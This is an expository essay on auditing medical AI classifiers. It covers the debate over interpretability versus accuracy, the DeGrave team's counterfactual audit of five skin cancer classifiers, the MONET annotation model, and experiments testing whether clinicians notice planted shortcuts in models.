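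London applies the same reasoning to models. If hospitals choose a less accurate model because they can interpret it, some patients will go undiagnosed. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits outweigh the risk (quoted in Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*).

He also draws a different lesson from the asthma case, that clinicians should use a model only for decisions on which it has been tested. He wants regulators to limit each model to specific, tested tasks, much as they approve a drug for stated conditions. Before hospitals adopt a model, he wants researchers to compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes.

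London is right about the standard of proof, but he leaves out how the team learned there was a problem to test for. A trial that sent home patients the model rated low-risk might have revealed it, but by harming participants with asthma. The readable rule let the team raise the problem with doctors before any patient was at risk.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque models may be worth using. But they argue that the more accurate of two models need not be better for patients, because a prediction helps only if a doctor responds to it well. People tend to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even minor mistakes, and experts in the field are especially prone to this. Studies also link this tendency to systems that users find opaque. If doctors ignore an accurate model for that reason, a less accurate one that they understand could do more good. Even if doctors' preference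 for models they understand is a prejudice, developers who want people to use their models have to take it into account.

Accuracy matters less for some uses than for others. In one study, some pathologists did not need a program to be very accurate, because it only drew their attention to suspicious areas they would examine anyway.

Their last objection is that the choice may be unnecessary. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that readable models can match black boxes, particularly on data made up of meaningful measurements. The additive models for pneumonia and intensive care readmission fit her claim. If she is right about health records in general, London's argument would rarely apply to them, though it could still apply to images.

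In their reply, Hatherley and colleagues weaken London's premise by showing that accuracy does not guarantee a benefit to patients, but they do not show that readable models bring one. Some of their evidence also favours London, because participants in a study with citizens' juries were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other settings.

Their argument also doesn't support the custom of adding a plot afterwards. They regard post hoc explanations as approximations that add uncertainty, because a doctor must also consider whether the explanation is faithful to the model. They also distinguish an explanation, which describes how the model reached a judgement, from a justification, which gives reasons to think the judgement is good. A SHAP plot offers only an explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximation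 can improve users' understanding of how a black box works and make clinicians working with models more accurate. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks explainability.

Grote argues that opacity makes it harder to tell whether a model will work in a new place, and harder for a doctor to know when to overrule it. He thinks London's comparison with drugs fails on the first point. If a drug trial includes the relevant groups of patients, researchers often assume that the drug's effect will carry over to other hospitals. But a model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the staff use a different camera or label their data differently. One program for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand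 it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor.

Grote is not satisfied with post hoc explanations either, since a saliency map shows clinicians where to look in an image but not what to see there. He doubts that very simple models are feasible for much of clinical medicine, and prefers deep networks with built-in parts that people can interpret, such as a mammogram network that incorporates the way radiologists reason from earlier cases. He concedes that being able to understand a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to work in other settings.

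The point about new hospitals matters most for an audit. An auditor who knows that a model relies on a hospital's markers can predict that it will fail where the markers differ, before anyone uses it there. A trial at one hospital can't provide that warning. London calls for tests on several datasets and continued checks after deployment, which narrows the disagreement. But as with the X-ray networks, such tests may not reveal why a model fails.

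### Whether a plot for a reviewer is an audit

An auditor must be able to find faults in a model and have them count against it. The papers on health records rarely show signs that anyone looked for faults. In 74 of the 76, the authors explained only the model they had already selected. The other two compared how different models made their predictions. Some authors may have used explanations privately to repair earlier versions, but a reviewer who sees only the final plot cannot know that.

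Caterson and colleagues describe one study in which researchers predicted deaths among people with severe mental illness. The researchers used counterfactual explanations, which show how a prediction would change if a patient's data were different. They obtained a spurious result and reported it as a sign of bias in the dataset. This is closer to an audit than a ranking that confirms expectations, because they treated the explanation as evidence against their own work.

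A plot that authors add to satisfy a reviewer usually falls well short of this. It can provide a lead, since a reviewer who notices a repeat test order near the top of a ranking can ask why it is there. But the authors choose which plot to print, and nobody has to follow up the lead with an experiment like the one in which DeGrave's team swapped markers between films. MI-CLAIM's sensitivity analysis is more promising because it requires authors to describe errors the model made with high confidence. The radiologist who found the chest drain shortcut also started with the model's mistakes, although she reviewed far more than five.

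Some TRIPOD+AI items that do not concern explanation could help an auditor more than a ranking would. Authors have to describe any relevant treatments that patients received and how they handled those treatments in developing the model, which is the information needed to explain the asthma pattern. They also have to report performance in key subgroups. Item 22 could help most because it covers the details outsiders need to run the model, which would let them test suspicions that never occurred to its developers. But the item also allows for proprietary models, and if a developer restricts access, outsiders may have only the plot that the developer chose to publish.

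## Dermatologists audit five skin cancer classifiers

In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five programs that judge whether a photograph of the skin shows melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. Two were phone apps whose developers had not published the models, so the team extracted the weights from the installation files. According to the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), nearly all patients survive at least five years if doctors find and treat melanoma early, so an app that wrongly reassures a patient could do serious harm by delaying treatment.

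DeGrave, Janizek and Lee had already audited the COVID-19 X-ray models. For the skin cancer classifiers, they worked with two dermatologists, Zhuo Ran Cai and Roxana Daneshjou, because the possible faults were harder to recognise than a letter in the corner of an X-ray. The colour, texture and pattern of a lesion (an abnormal patch of skin, such as a mole) all occupy the same part of the image, so a saliency map that highlights the lesion can't show which of them affected the prediction. The team tried three kinds of saliency map on one classifier and learned little except that the classifier probably relied on the lesion.

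The team therefore used counterfactual images. For each photograph, a program produced one version that the classifier labeled benign and another that it labeled malignant, and the dermatologists described how the two differed.

### Where the five classifiers came from

The account that follows comes mainly from DeGrave's dissertation, which reprints the study in revised form.

| Classifier | What it is | Source of the weights | Training images |
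|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | A reproduction of an academic classifier from 2017 | Public download | Dermoscopic and clinical |
| ModelDerm 2018 | An academic classifier, a later version of which is approved for use in Europe | Public download | Clinical |
| Scanoma | A phone app | Extracted from the app | Unpublished |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | A phone app | Extracted from the app | Unpublished |
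| SIIM-ISIC | A smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 competition | Trained by the team | Dermoscopic |

Clinical images are ordinary photographs. Doctors take dermoscopic images through a dermatoscope, an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers.

Other developers refused to share their weights. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, the preprint of the study, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues cite two such systems from 2020. One diagnoses a range of skin diseases, and the other covers 134 skin disorders and comes from Han's group, which also built ModelDerm. ModelDerm's developers withheld its latest version because they planned to commercialise it. The audit therefore applies to the 2018 version, and the version approved in Europe may have different faults.

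The audit required access to the classifiers' weights, which a web portal that returns only a score does not provide. The team needed the weights to calculate how a classifier's output would change with each pixel, a step in training the program that alters the images. The team rebuilt the classifiers in a single software system and compared the copies with the originals on 1,000 images. The outputs correlated at 0.99 for Scanoma and 0.96 for ModelDerm.

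The team's version of the Smart Skin Cancer Detection network matched the app's exactly, but the team prepared the images differently. In the app, the user draws a box around the mole, and the app stretches the contents to a square. The team instead cropped the centre of each photograph, which reduced the correlation with the app's procedure to 0.92. The audit's findings therefore apply to the network and exclude errors that a user could cause by drawing the box badly.

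The competition winner was too large to audit. It combined 90 networks and applied each to eight flipped or rotated copies of the image, so every prediction required running a network 720 times. The team trained a version with three networks, which had an AUC of 0.966 in cross-validation, compared with 0.985 for the original.

### Poor performance on new patients

The team tested the classifiers only on melanomas and on harmless lesions that resemble them, such as moles and seborrhoeic keratoses (wart-like growths). It took 20,260 dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive, a public collection that shows mostly light skin, and 889 clinical images from Fitzpatrick17k, which includes more skin tones but has less reliable diagnoses.

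A third dataset, DDI, contained 282 images from Stanford clinics. It became public only after the team had obtained the classifiers, so none could have been trained on it. All five performed unsatisfactorily on it. DeGrave suggests that its darker skin tones and rarer diseases may be responsible. The lesions were also probably harder than usual to classify, because each had looked suspicious enough for a doctor to biopsy it.

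### How the generator makes a counterfactual image

The method, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, comes from Singla and colleagues (2020). It trains a generator, a network that alters a photograph to move the classifier's score toward a chosen target, while the classifier stays fixed. In one example, Scanoma scored a lesion 0.82, where anything above 0.5 counts as malignant. The generator's benign version scored 0.08 and its malignant version 0.94. The benign version had lighter, more even pigment and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin.

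During training, the generator tries to minimise the sum of three penalties:

L = L_realism + 3 × L_similarity + L_target

The target penalty is large when the classifier's score for the altered image, p, is far from the requested score, t. The penalty is t ln(t/p) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − p)). For a target of 0.95, a score of 0.08 gives a penalty of about 2.2, while a score of 0.94 gives about 0.001. The generator learns from this penalty which changes affect the classifier.

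With only this penalty, the generator could produce meaningless noise that happened to get the right score. The realism penalty prevents this using a discriminator, like those in the CycleGAN from the COVID-19 study. The penalty is smaller when the discriminator classifies the generator's image as a real photograph.

The similarity penalty keeps the altered image close to the original. The program feeds the altered image back into the generator with the original's score as the target, then measures pixel by pixel how far the result differs from the original. It also has the generator reproduce the original directly. The team gave this penalty a weight of 3. Singla and colleagues had suggested 100, but the team reduced it until a person could see the difference between the benign and malignant versions. A higher weight would hide subtle changes from an auditor, while a lower one would let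 the altered image differ more from the patient's photograph.

The CycleGAN learned only from the two groups of films, but this generator trains against a particular classifier, so its changes should show what that classifier uses.

### Leaving irrelevant features alone

In the original method, the discriminator also received the target score. It compared an image meant to score 0.95, for example, with real photographs that the classifier had scored around 0.95. The generator could then get images past the discriminator by adding any feature common in those photographs, even one that had no effect on the classifier. If malignant lesions in the collection often had a ruler beside them, the generator might add a ruler, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on it.

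DeGrave and colleagues removed the target score from the discriminator, so it scored images only on whether they looked like real photographs of any lesion. To test the change, they trained a classifier on images without any artificial mark and two generators on images in which every melanoma had a red dot in the corner. The classifier was unlikely to depend on the dot because its training images had none. Only the generator with the original type of discriminator changed the dot along with the diagnosis.

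This demonstration is convincing for a dot that is separate from everything else in the image, but features that occur together are harder to separate. If dark lesions in real photographs nearly always have browner skin around them, even the new discriminator might classify an image with only the lesion darkened as fake, so the generator might darken both. Comparing the benign version with the malignant one, instead of with the original photograph, removes changes that the generator makes to every image, but it would not remove this change to the surrounding skin.

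The team trained ten generators, one for each pairing of a classifier with one of the two larger collections. Training each one took between a week and a month on one graphics card. The team also changed the generator's design so that it could reproduce fine details such as hairs, which the earlier version had blurred. Without that change, the dermatologists could hardly have found that hair affected the predictions.

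### Two dermatologists and 960 pairs

Before looking for differences, the team discarded the altered versions of a photograph unless both fell on the intended side of the classifier's cutoff. The two dermatologists then separately checked the images for visual defects, such as marks resembling water droplets, and the team dropped any image that either rejected. It kept a photograph only if the altered versions for all five classifiers passed, so that differences between classifiers would not come from differences between patients.

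Ninety-two clinical photographs passed, and the team used 100 dermoscopic images to roughly match that number. Across five classifiers, this gave 960 pairs of altered images. The strict rule made the comparison fair, but it excluded a lesion if even one generator failed to alter it convincingly. If classifiers rely on unusual features in such lesions, the audit would have missed those features.

Cai and Daneshjou, each with six years' experience, annotated the pairs independently. For each pair, they first chose the image more likely to show melanoma, then listed the differences and recorded which image had more of each feature. They did not know which image the classifier had labeled malignant, or which classifier the pair came from, and the program shuffled the order of the pairs. These precautions matter because both dermatologists were authors of the study. The X-ray study's comparison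 of saliency maps had no such blinding.

For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist described the differences in their own words. The team then grouped similar descriptions, such as "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent", into a shared list. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could choose from the list or add new terms, which let them record unexpected features. The final list for dermoscopic images contained 45 features. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so annotating all 960 would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours. By comparison, the team in Münster took four hours to review its whole model.

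To combine the annotations, the team counted how often the dermatologists noted each feature in each direction. Suppose 100 pairs for one classifier give 200 readings, and the dermatologists note more hair in the benign image in 60 of them (30 per cent) and more in the malignant image in 20 (10 per cent). Because the first share is more than twice the second, the team would link hair with benign predictions. If the shares were 18 and 10 per cent, it would record no consistent direction.

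### The features the classifiers shared

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier on both kinds of image, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. It nearly always appeared in the malignant version, which agrees with how dermatologists judge lesions. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type of image it had never been trained on.

All five classifiers also responded to the number of colours in a lesion, usually giving higher scores to lesions with more colours. On dermoscopic images, DeepDerm and the two apps responded to irregular pigment networks, which dermatologists also look for. Some classifiers, most clearly SIIM-ISIC, responded to a blue-white veil, a hazy area that earlier research had linked specifically to melanoma.

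A classifier can use relevant features and still be wrong. Scanoma classified one benign lesion as malignant partly because it was dark and had an irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the team said they would have had it biopsied. This error is easier to accept than one based on irrelevant features, since a careful doctor might make it for the same reason.

ModelDerm made a more troubling error on another lesion, classifying a melanoma as benign. The version of the image that it would have classified as malignant had lighter pigment, more redness and less hair on the surrounding skin. A dermatologist would not expect lighter pigment to make melanoma more likely. In the preprint, the team compared the redness with a pattern seen in a different, precancerous condition. In the revised text, they wrote instead that the redness did not match the pink rim sometimes seen around melanomas.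 The altered image showed what would change the prediction, but the experts still had to interpret the change, and their interpretation differed between the preprint and the revision.

### Background skin and opposite conclusions

The classifiers differed most in how they used the skin around the lesion. Brown spots there pushed some classifiers towards a malignant prediction and others towards a benign one. Hair was usually associated with benign predictions on dermoscopic images but sometimes with malignant ones on clinical images. A net-like texture in the background skin lowered the malignancy scores of Scanoma and ModelDerm, and the dermatologists rarely noted it for the other classifiers. In one case, Scanoma classified a benign lesion as malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked that texture.

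These features are less clearly shortcuts than the letters on chest X-rays were. Daneshjou told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that the link between hairiness and the likelihood of melanoma was incorrect and that an audit would give developers a chance to correct it. DeGrave notes that hair may indicate where on the body a lesion is. Location could help predict risk, but a classifier that used hair this way would still misjudge a melanoma on hairy skin.

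Brown spots are more plausible as a real sign of melanoma, because they can indicate age or sun damage, and sun exposure raises the risk of melanoma. No established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes them. But DeGrave cites a later study in which paying attention to sun damage around a lesion helped people diagnose actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition. The same study found sun damage more often around melanomas than around harmless moles. A dermatologist who deleted every unfamiliar feature might therefore remove a useful one, as could happen with the curves in the Münster model.

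However, that evidence cannot justify how all five classifiers use brown spots. If sun damage makes melanoma more likely, a classifier that counts brown spots as evidence against melanoma is probably using them wrongly. Comparing several classifiers on the same photographs revealed this disagreement, which an audit of only one would have missed.

The dermatologists also noted that one version of an image was often pinker than the other. Redness from inflammation usually affects part of the skin, but this tint tended to cover the whole background evenly, which suggested a difference in lighting or camera settings. For SIIM-ISIC, they noted the tint in the same direction in 42 per cent of dermoscopic pairs, more than for any other classifier. On clinical images, they noted that darker photographs and cooler colours affected SIIM-ISIC.

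### Agreement did not track accuracy

The dermatologists first answered which image looked more like melanoma, and the team used Cohen's kappa to measure how far each classifier agreed with them. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less than that. Most classifiers generally agreed with the dermatologists. ModelDerm's kappa was negative on dermoscopic images, so the version it classified as malignant tended to look more benign to the dermatologists. It also agreed poorly with them on clinical images, the type it was built for.

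Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists on both types of image, although other classifiers distinguished melanomas from harmless lesions more accurately. SIIM-ISIC, for example, was the most accurate on clinical photographs even though it was trained on none. Overlap between its training and test images does not explain this lead.

Kappa measures whether the changes that raise a classifier's score also make a lesion look worse to a dermatologist, but not whether the classifier gives those changes the right weight or how it handles photographs the generator could not alter well. A hospital that chose the classifier whose reasons looked most familiar would have chosen Scanoma and given up accuracy. Choosing SIIM-ISIC instead would also carry a risk, because it was the classifier most often linked to tint and darker background skin, which may change with the camera.

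### Shifting the colour of 20,260 images

The findings so far depend on the assumption that the generators altered only what mattered to each classifier. To check one finding without the generators, the team directly changed the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and measured how each classifier's score changed.

A computer normally stores a colour as amounts of red, green and blue. The team converted the images to a system called CIELUV, which separates lightness (L*) from two numbers that describe the tint (u* and v*). It then added the same small amount to the tint of every pixel, left the lightness alone, and converted the image back. By choosing shifts on a circle around zero, the team could try every hue at equal strength:

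(u*, v*) → (u* + 20 cos θ, v* + 20 sin θ)

The angle θ sets the hue, so one angle makes the image pinker and the opposite angle makes it greener. The team chose the radius of 20 by eye so that the change would be visible but still plausible in a real photograph. Digital cameras make a similar adjustment when they correct for the colour of the light.

DeepDerm gave pinker images lower scores and Scanoma gave them higher ones, which matched the dermatologists' annotations and the direction seen in the generated pairs. DeepDerm's scores fell by 0.17 on average, the largest average change for any classifier. With a cutoff of 0.5, a fall of that size would lower a score from 0.60 to 0.43, turning a warning into a reassurance. The same lesion could therefore get a different answer when photographed under a different lamp. Two other methods of shifting colour gave consistent results.

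Like the marker swap in the X-ray audit, this experiment is the strongest evidence in its study. It also used thousands of images that had not gone through the screening. But the shift changed the tint of the lesion as well as the background, so it confirms that the classifiers respond to the colour of the whole photograph but doesn't show that they respond to the background skin specifically. The test also covers only one of the many features on the list. DeGrave explains that no available technique could reliably add or remove a feature such as an irregular pigment network without altering others. The evidence for the other features still comes from the generators.

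### Dark skin or a dark photograph

A similar test failed to settle a more important question about background skin color. In the clinical pairs, darker background skin was the second most frequent difference overall, and it consistently appeared in the malignant version. The darkening sometimes formed a ring around the lesion or fell in a shadow, and sometimes covered all the skin. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed almost only light skin.

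Daneshjou and colleagues showed in 2022 that skin classifiers perform worse on darker skin, and the new finding could partly explain why. A classifier that scores dark skin as more malignant would raise more false alarms among patients who have it. But the same change in an image could also represent dimmer light. Lighting could affect patients unequally too, because manufacturers have often designed cameras to expose light skin correctly, and a flash can cause reflections on dark skin.

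To distinguish between the two explanations, the team brightened and darkened the clinical photographs using three methods. The effect on the classifiers varied considerably with the method, so the team could not draw a firm conclusion. In the preprint, DeGrave and colleagues had written that their method uncovered the bias without being directed to look for it. In the revised version, they say only that the study suggests several ways unequal performance might arise, and that further work would have to confirm them. The revision is justified, because an auditor who told a hospital, based on the preprint, that the bias was established would have claimed more than the images supported.

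### What the annotations cannot measure

The differences that the dermatologists noted most often aren't necessarily the ones that most influence a classifier. If a classifier is extremely sensitive to tint, the generator needs to add only a trace of pink to change its score, and the similarity penalty discourages it from adding more. A dermatologist may not notice the trace. A feature with a weaker effect requires a more visible change, so it could appear in the annotations more often.

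The two annotators typically agreed on whether a feature mattered and in which direction, but they noted it in different shares of the image pairs, so DeGrave advises against detailed comparisons of the frequencies. Their agreement on direction is reassuring after the earlier experiment in Münster, where twelve doctors hardly agreed on which curves to include in a model. But describing how two images differ is easier than judging whether a risk curve is medically right, and two annotators are too few to show how much dermatologists in general would vary. A dermoscopy specialist, for example, might concentrate on the classic patterns and overlook the lighting.

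Grouping the free text also involves judgement. In the preprint, the team described the background feature that affected Scanoma and ModelDerm as textured skin, giving skin grooves as an example. In the revised version, they described it as reticulation, a net-like texture. DeGrave acknowledges that there is no single correct way to sort such descriptions, and another team might have used broader or narrower categories.

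The audit may miss some features that a classifier uses. The generators resemble CycleGANs, which struggle to make large changes of shape, so they may seldom alter the size of a lesion even if the classifier relies on it. Dermatologists routinely consider a lesion's size and asymmetry, but an auditor who found neither among the main features could not conclude that the classifier ignores them. The audit may also miss stitches and other objects that rarely appear in the photographs, because the generator has had little chance to learn how to add them.

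The dermatologists also annotate each feature separately. Suppose redness raises a classifier's cancer score around a pale lesion but lowers it around a dark one. The dermatologists would record redness in both directions, and the team would list it as having no consistent effect. The additive models for pneumonia and readmission could show such an interaction as a heatmap of the two inputs, but this method has no equivalent.

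A classifier may also use patterns that people have no name for. For example, networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find hard to do. Researchers have only partly explained how the networks do it. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* applies a related method to such cases, including classifiers that predict risk factors for heart disease from the retina and race from chest X-rays. It too trains an image generator against a classifier whose weights stay fixed. The resulting images may make an unfamiliar pattern visible, but people must still recognise and describe it before they can decide whether a classifier should use it.

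The red dot test checked the generator, and the colour test checked one of the dermatologists' findings. Neither measured how many faults the dermatologists missed. To measure that, the team would have had to train a classifier with a known fault, hide it among the others, and see whether the dermatologists described the fault. DeGrave reports no attempt to repair the five classifiers, so the study does not show whether developers could use the findings to improve them. He recommends using the method to find faults before developers pay for slower, more expensive tests at several hospitals.

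### Automating the annotation with MONET

Experts spent many hours on the annotation and would have to repeat it for every new classifier. In *Transparent medical image AI via an image–text foundation model grounded in medical literature* (2024), Kim, Gadgil, DeGrave, Cai, Daneshjou, Lee and colleagues introduced MONET, a program that can do some of this work. They trained it on 105,550 skin images paired with descriptions from medical articles and textbooks. The training moves the numerical representation of each image closer to that of its own description and further from those of other descriptions.

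A user can then give MONET an image and a phrase such as "ulcer" or "blue-white veil" and get a score for how well they match. Dermatologists checked MONET's annotations and found them accurate, and it performed about as well as models trained on images that experts had labelled for each feature. Because MONET can score thousands of real photographs, an auditor can use it to find which features are unusually common among the images a classifier gets wrong.

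In the chest drain case, a person had to recognise what the films in a cluster had in common. MONET can suggest a name for the shared feature, but only from phrases the auditor supplies. In the free-text stage of the 2023 audit, by contrast, the dermatologists could report features that nobody had listed in advance. MONET is also limited to concepts its sources describe, and medical articles are more likely to mention an ulcer than the tint of a photograph.

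MONET's results are also weaker evidence about the classifier, because MONET only describes images as they are. If a classifier often fails on hairy skin, the hair may be responsible, or hairy skin may be more common in photographs from a clinic with poor lighting. With a generated pair or a colour shift, an auditor changes the image and measures the classifier's response. An auditor could use MONET to find a few suspect features in thousands of photographs, then test those by altering the images and ask a dermatologist whether the classifier ought to respond as it does.

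## Experiments on whether clinicians notice a faulty model

Nobody could count the faults that the dermatologists missed in the five skin cancer classifiers, because nobody knew in advance what the faults were. Researchers can count misses if they plant flaws in a model before anyone inspects it. Much of the direct evidence on whether people notice planted flaws comes from three experiments published between 2020 and 2023, only one of which tested clinicians.

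### A pneumonia model that relied on age

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. In an online survey, the clinicians worked through nine written cases of patients whose breathing had suddenly failed. Each case gave the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each case, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) had contributed to the breathing failure, since more than one could be a cause. Accuracy is the share of these three assessments per case that were correct.

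The first two cases included no model predictions and measured each clinician's baseline. The next six included predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. In the last case, a hypothetical colleague gave advice. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with a heatmap laid over the X-ray.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, and left out the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and expected participants to notice the fault and stop relying on the predictions.

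| What the clinicians saw | Change from baseline in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No model | | 73.0% |
| Sound model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | 75.9% |
| Sound model with heatmap | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | 63.9% |

Each accuracy below the first row is the baseline plus the reported change. The baseline has a confidence interval of 68.3 to 77.8 per cent. Each clinician made nine assessments with a biased model, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per clinician. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

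The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the lost points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have done slight harm, had no effect or helped modestly. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have recovered less than two thirds of the loss, so a larger trial might show that the heatmaps help a little but would be unlikely to show that they solve the problem. With the sound model, the heatmaps seemed to add 1.5 points, which could also be chance.

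This experiment measured diagnosis, so it shows only indirectly whether anyone noticed the fault. The clinicians judged written cases in a survey, were not asked to look for faults, and each saw a biased model's predictions in only three cases. Their median age was 34, and specialists who read X-rays all day might have understood the heatmaps better. But these clinicians and conditions are relevant to the common hope that explanations will help clinicians check models during ordinary care. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, and the trial gives little reason to expect heatmaps to make that review effective.

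### Noticing a strange map and approving the model anyway

Jabbour and colleagues could not tell whether the clinicians overlooked the highlighted bones or saw them and trusted the model anyway. An earlier experiment suggests the second can happen. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several faults in image classifiers, then tested the saliency maps and the people who read them.

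To test the maps, the researchers trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, but placed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97 per cent of empty backgrounds "correctly", so it had learned to rely on the background. The researchers compared the maps with the map expected if only the background mattered, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical images. All 15 methods of making a map scored between 0.78 and 0.98, so the maps contained the evidence of the fault.

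Fifty-four participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. With two of the three saliency methods, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for a model that used a shortcut. With the third, it was 3 for both. For every method, most participants said that the shortcut model's map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Yet the ratings varied widely, and some participants still recommended the shortcut model.

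Participants rejected other faulty models more firmly. A model trained with wrong labels received medians of 1, 2 and 1. Participants also rejected a model whose last layer had random weights, and one that was judging breeds it had never been trained on. In all these cases they relied mainly on the predicted breeds, which were visibly wrong, and seldom on the maps. Judging a model by its predictions is sensible, but it fails when the model relies on a shortcut. A model that recognises collapsed lungs by their chest drains gives the right answer for most patients, so an auditor who looks for wrong answers may approve it.

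The maps were also less informative about the other faults. When the team trained one model with an image's correct label and another with the wrong label, the two models' maps of that image had similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.99. Several methods produced nearly the same map before and after the team replaced the weights in the network's upper layers with random numbers. An auditor using one of those methods could not find a fault in those layers from the map.

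Adebayo and colleagues caution that most people can recognise a dog breed, or at least tell when a label is wrong, and that they might rely less on a model's predictions in a field they do not know. A clinician diagnosing a difficult case is between these two situations, knowing enough to question an answer but not enough to be certain of the right one.

### A hospital tag on children's hand X-rays

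In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters if an auditor is looking for a particular fault. They planted shortcuts in models that estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grade knee arthritis or recognise dog breeds. The shortcuts were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a striped pattern and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

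A planted flaw is useful only if the model really uses it. The team therefore took images without the tag that a model had placed in some other age group, added the tag, and measured how many changed to the tagged group:

shortcut score = P(model predicts the tagged group after the tag is added, given that it predicted another group before)

A score above 0.85 counted as a shortcut model. A clean model had to score below 0.1 for every shortcut and every group.

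The team then compared saliency maps using the same similarity score as in 2020. It treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the averages for the tag on hand X-rays, with four methods of making the map:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged films, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
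| Shortcut model and clean model, on films without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Shortcut model and clean model, on tagged films | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

An auditor who suspects the tag can choose a tagged film, request the map for the matching age group, and see the tag highlighted. But the last row shows that the clean model's maps of tagged films resembled the shortcut model's. The methods tended to highlight the tag even when the model did not rely on it, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that a sound model relied on it. DeGrave's team avoided this mistake with the COVID-19 networks by swapping the markers between films and measuring the change in the prediction. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew to look for it.

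The middle row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and happens to see only films without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning here. Their numbers are less clear, since by their own scale the similarity between the two models' maps was weak for three of the four methods. The practical conclusion still seems right, because an auditor rarely has a clean version of the model for comparison, and a map of an untagged film cannot highlight the tag.

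### Why a known suspect is easier to find

Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital's tag appears on 2 per cent of its films. An auditor who looks at 30 random maps has a 55 per cent chance of seeing no tagged film (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). An auditor who suspects the tag can pick 30 tagged films and compare them with 30 others, and can also choose which of the model's outputs to explain. In the hand X-ray model, the tag was evidence for one of five age groups, and Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for that group to confirm the shortcut.

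Other kinds of explanation depend even more on what the auditor already suspects. In a concept test, the user collects images that share a feature, such as a tag, and a program measures how sensitive the model's output is to that feature. The team tested the planted shortcuts and six areas of the hand and wrist that radiologists inspect to estimate bone age. The test detected reliance on the tag and the stripes. Scores for the six medical concepts, however, did not differ significantly between clean and shortcut models, so a radiologist who tested only those concepts would have found nothing wrong.

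The third method ranks the training images by how much each influenced a prediction. If a model relies on the tag, the top-ranked images for a tagged film will tend to have tags too. The auditor must still choose a tagged film and realise that the tag is what the images have in common.

To see what people did with these explanations, the team recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They rated dog breed classifiers on the same scale of 1 to 5. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

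| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants who saw any of the explanations gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it 4. The study marks this difference as statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants who saw influential training images gave the clean model the same rating. Only the combination of a warning and a concept test brought the median down to 2. The warning alone did not lower the rating, so suspicion helped only when participants also had a tool that directly addressed what they suspected.

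Despite these results, people can discover unexpected shortcuts with saliency maps. DeGrave's team used them to find the letters on the COVID-19 films, which it had not planted. But the team already had reason to doubt its networks, because they did much worse on films from elsewhere, and it examined far more than a handful of maps. The participants in the two experiments had little comparable evidence and could not follow up a suspicion with another test.

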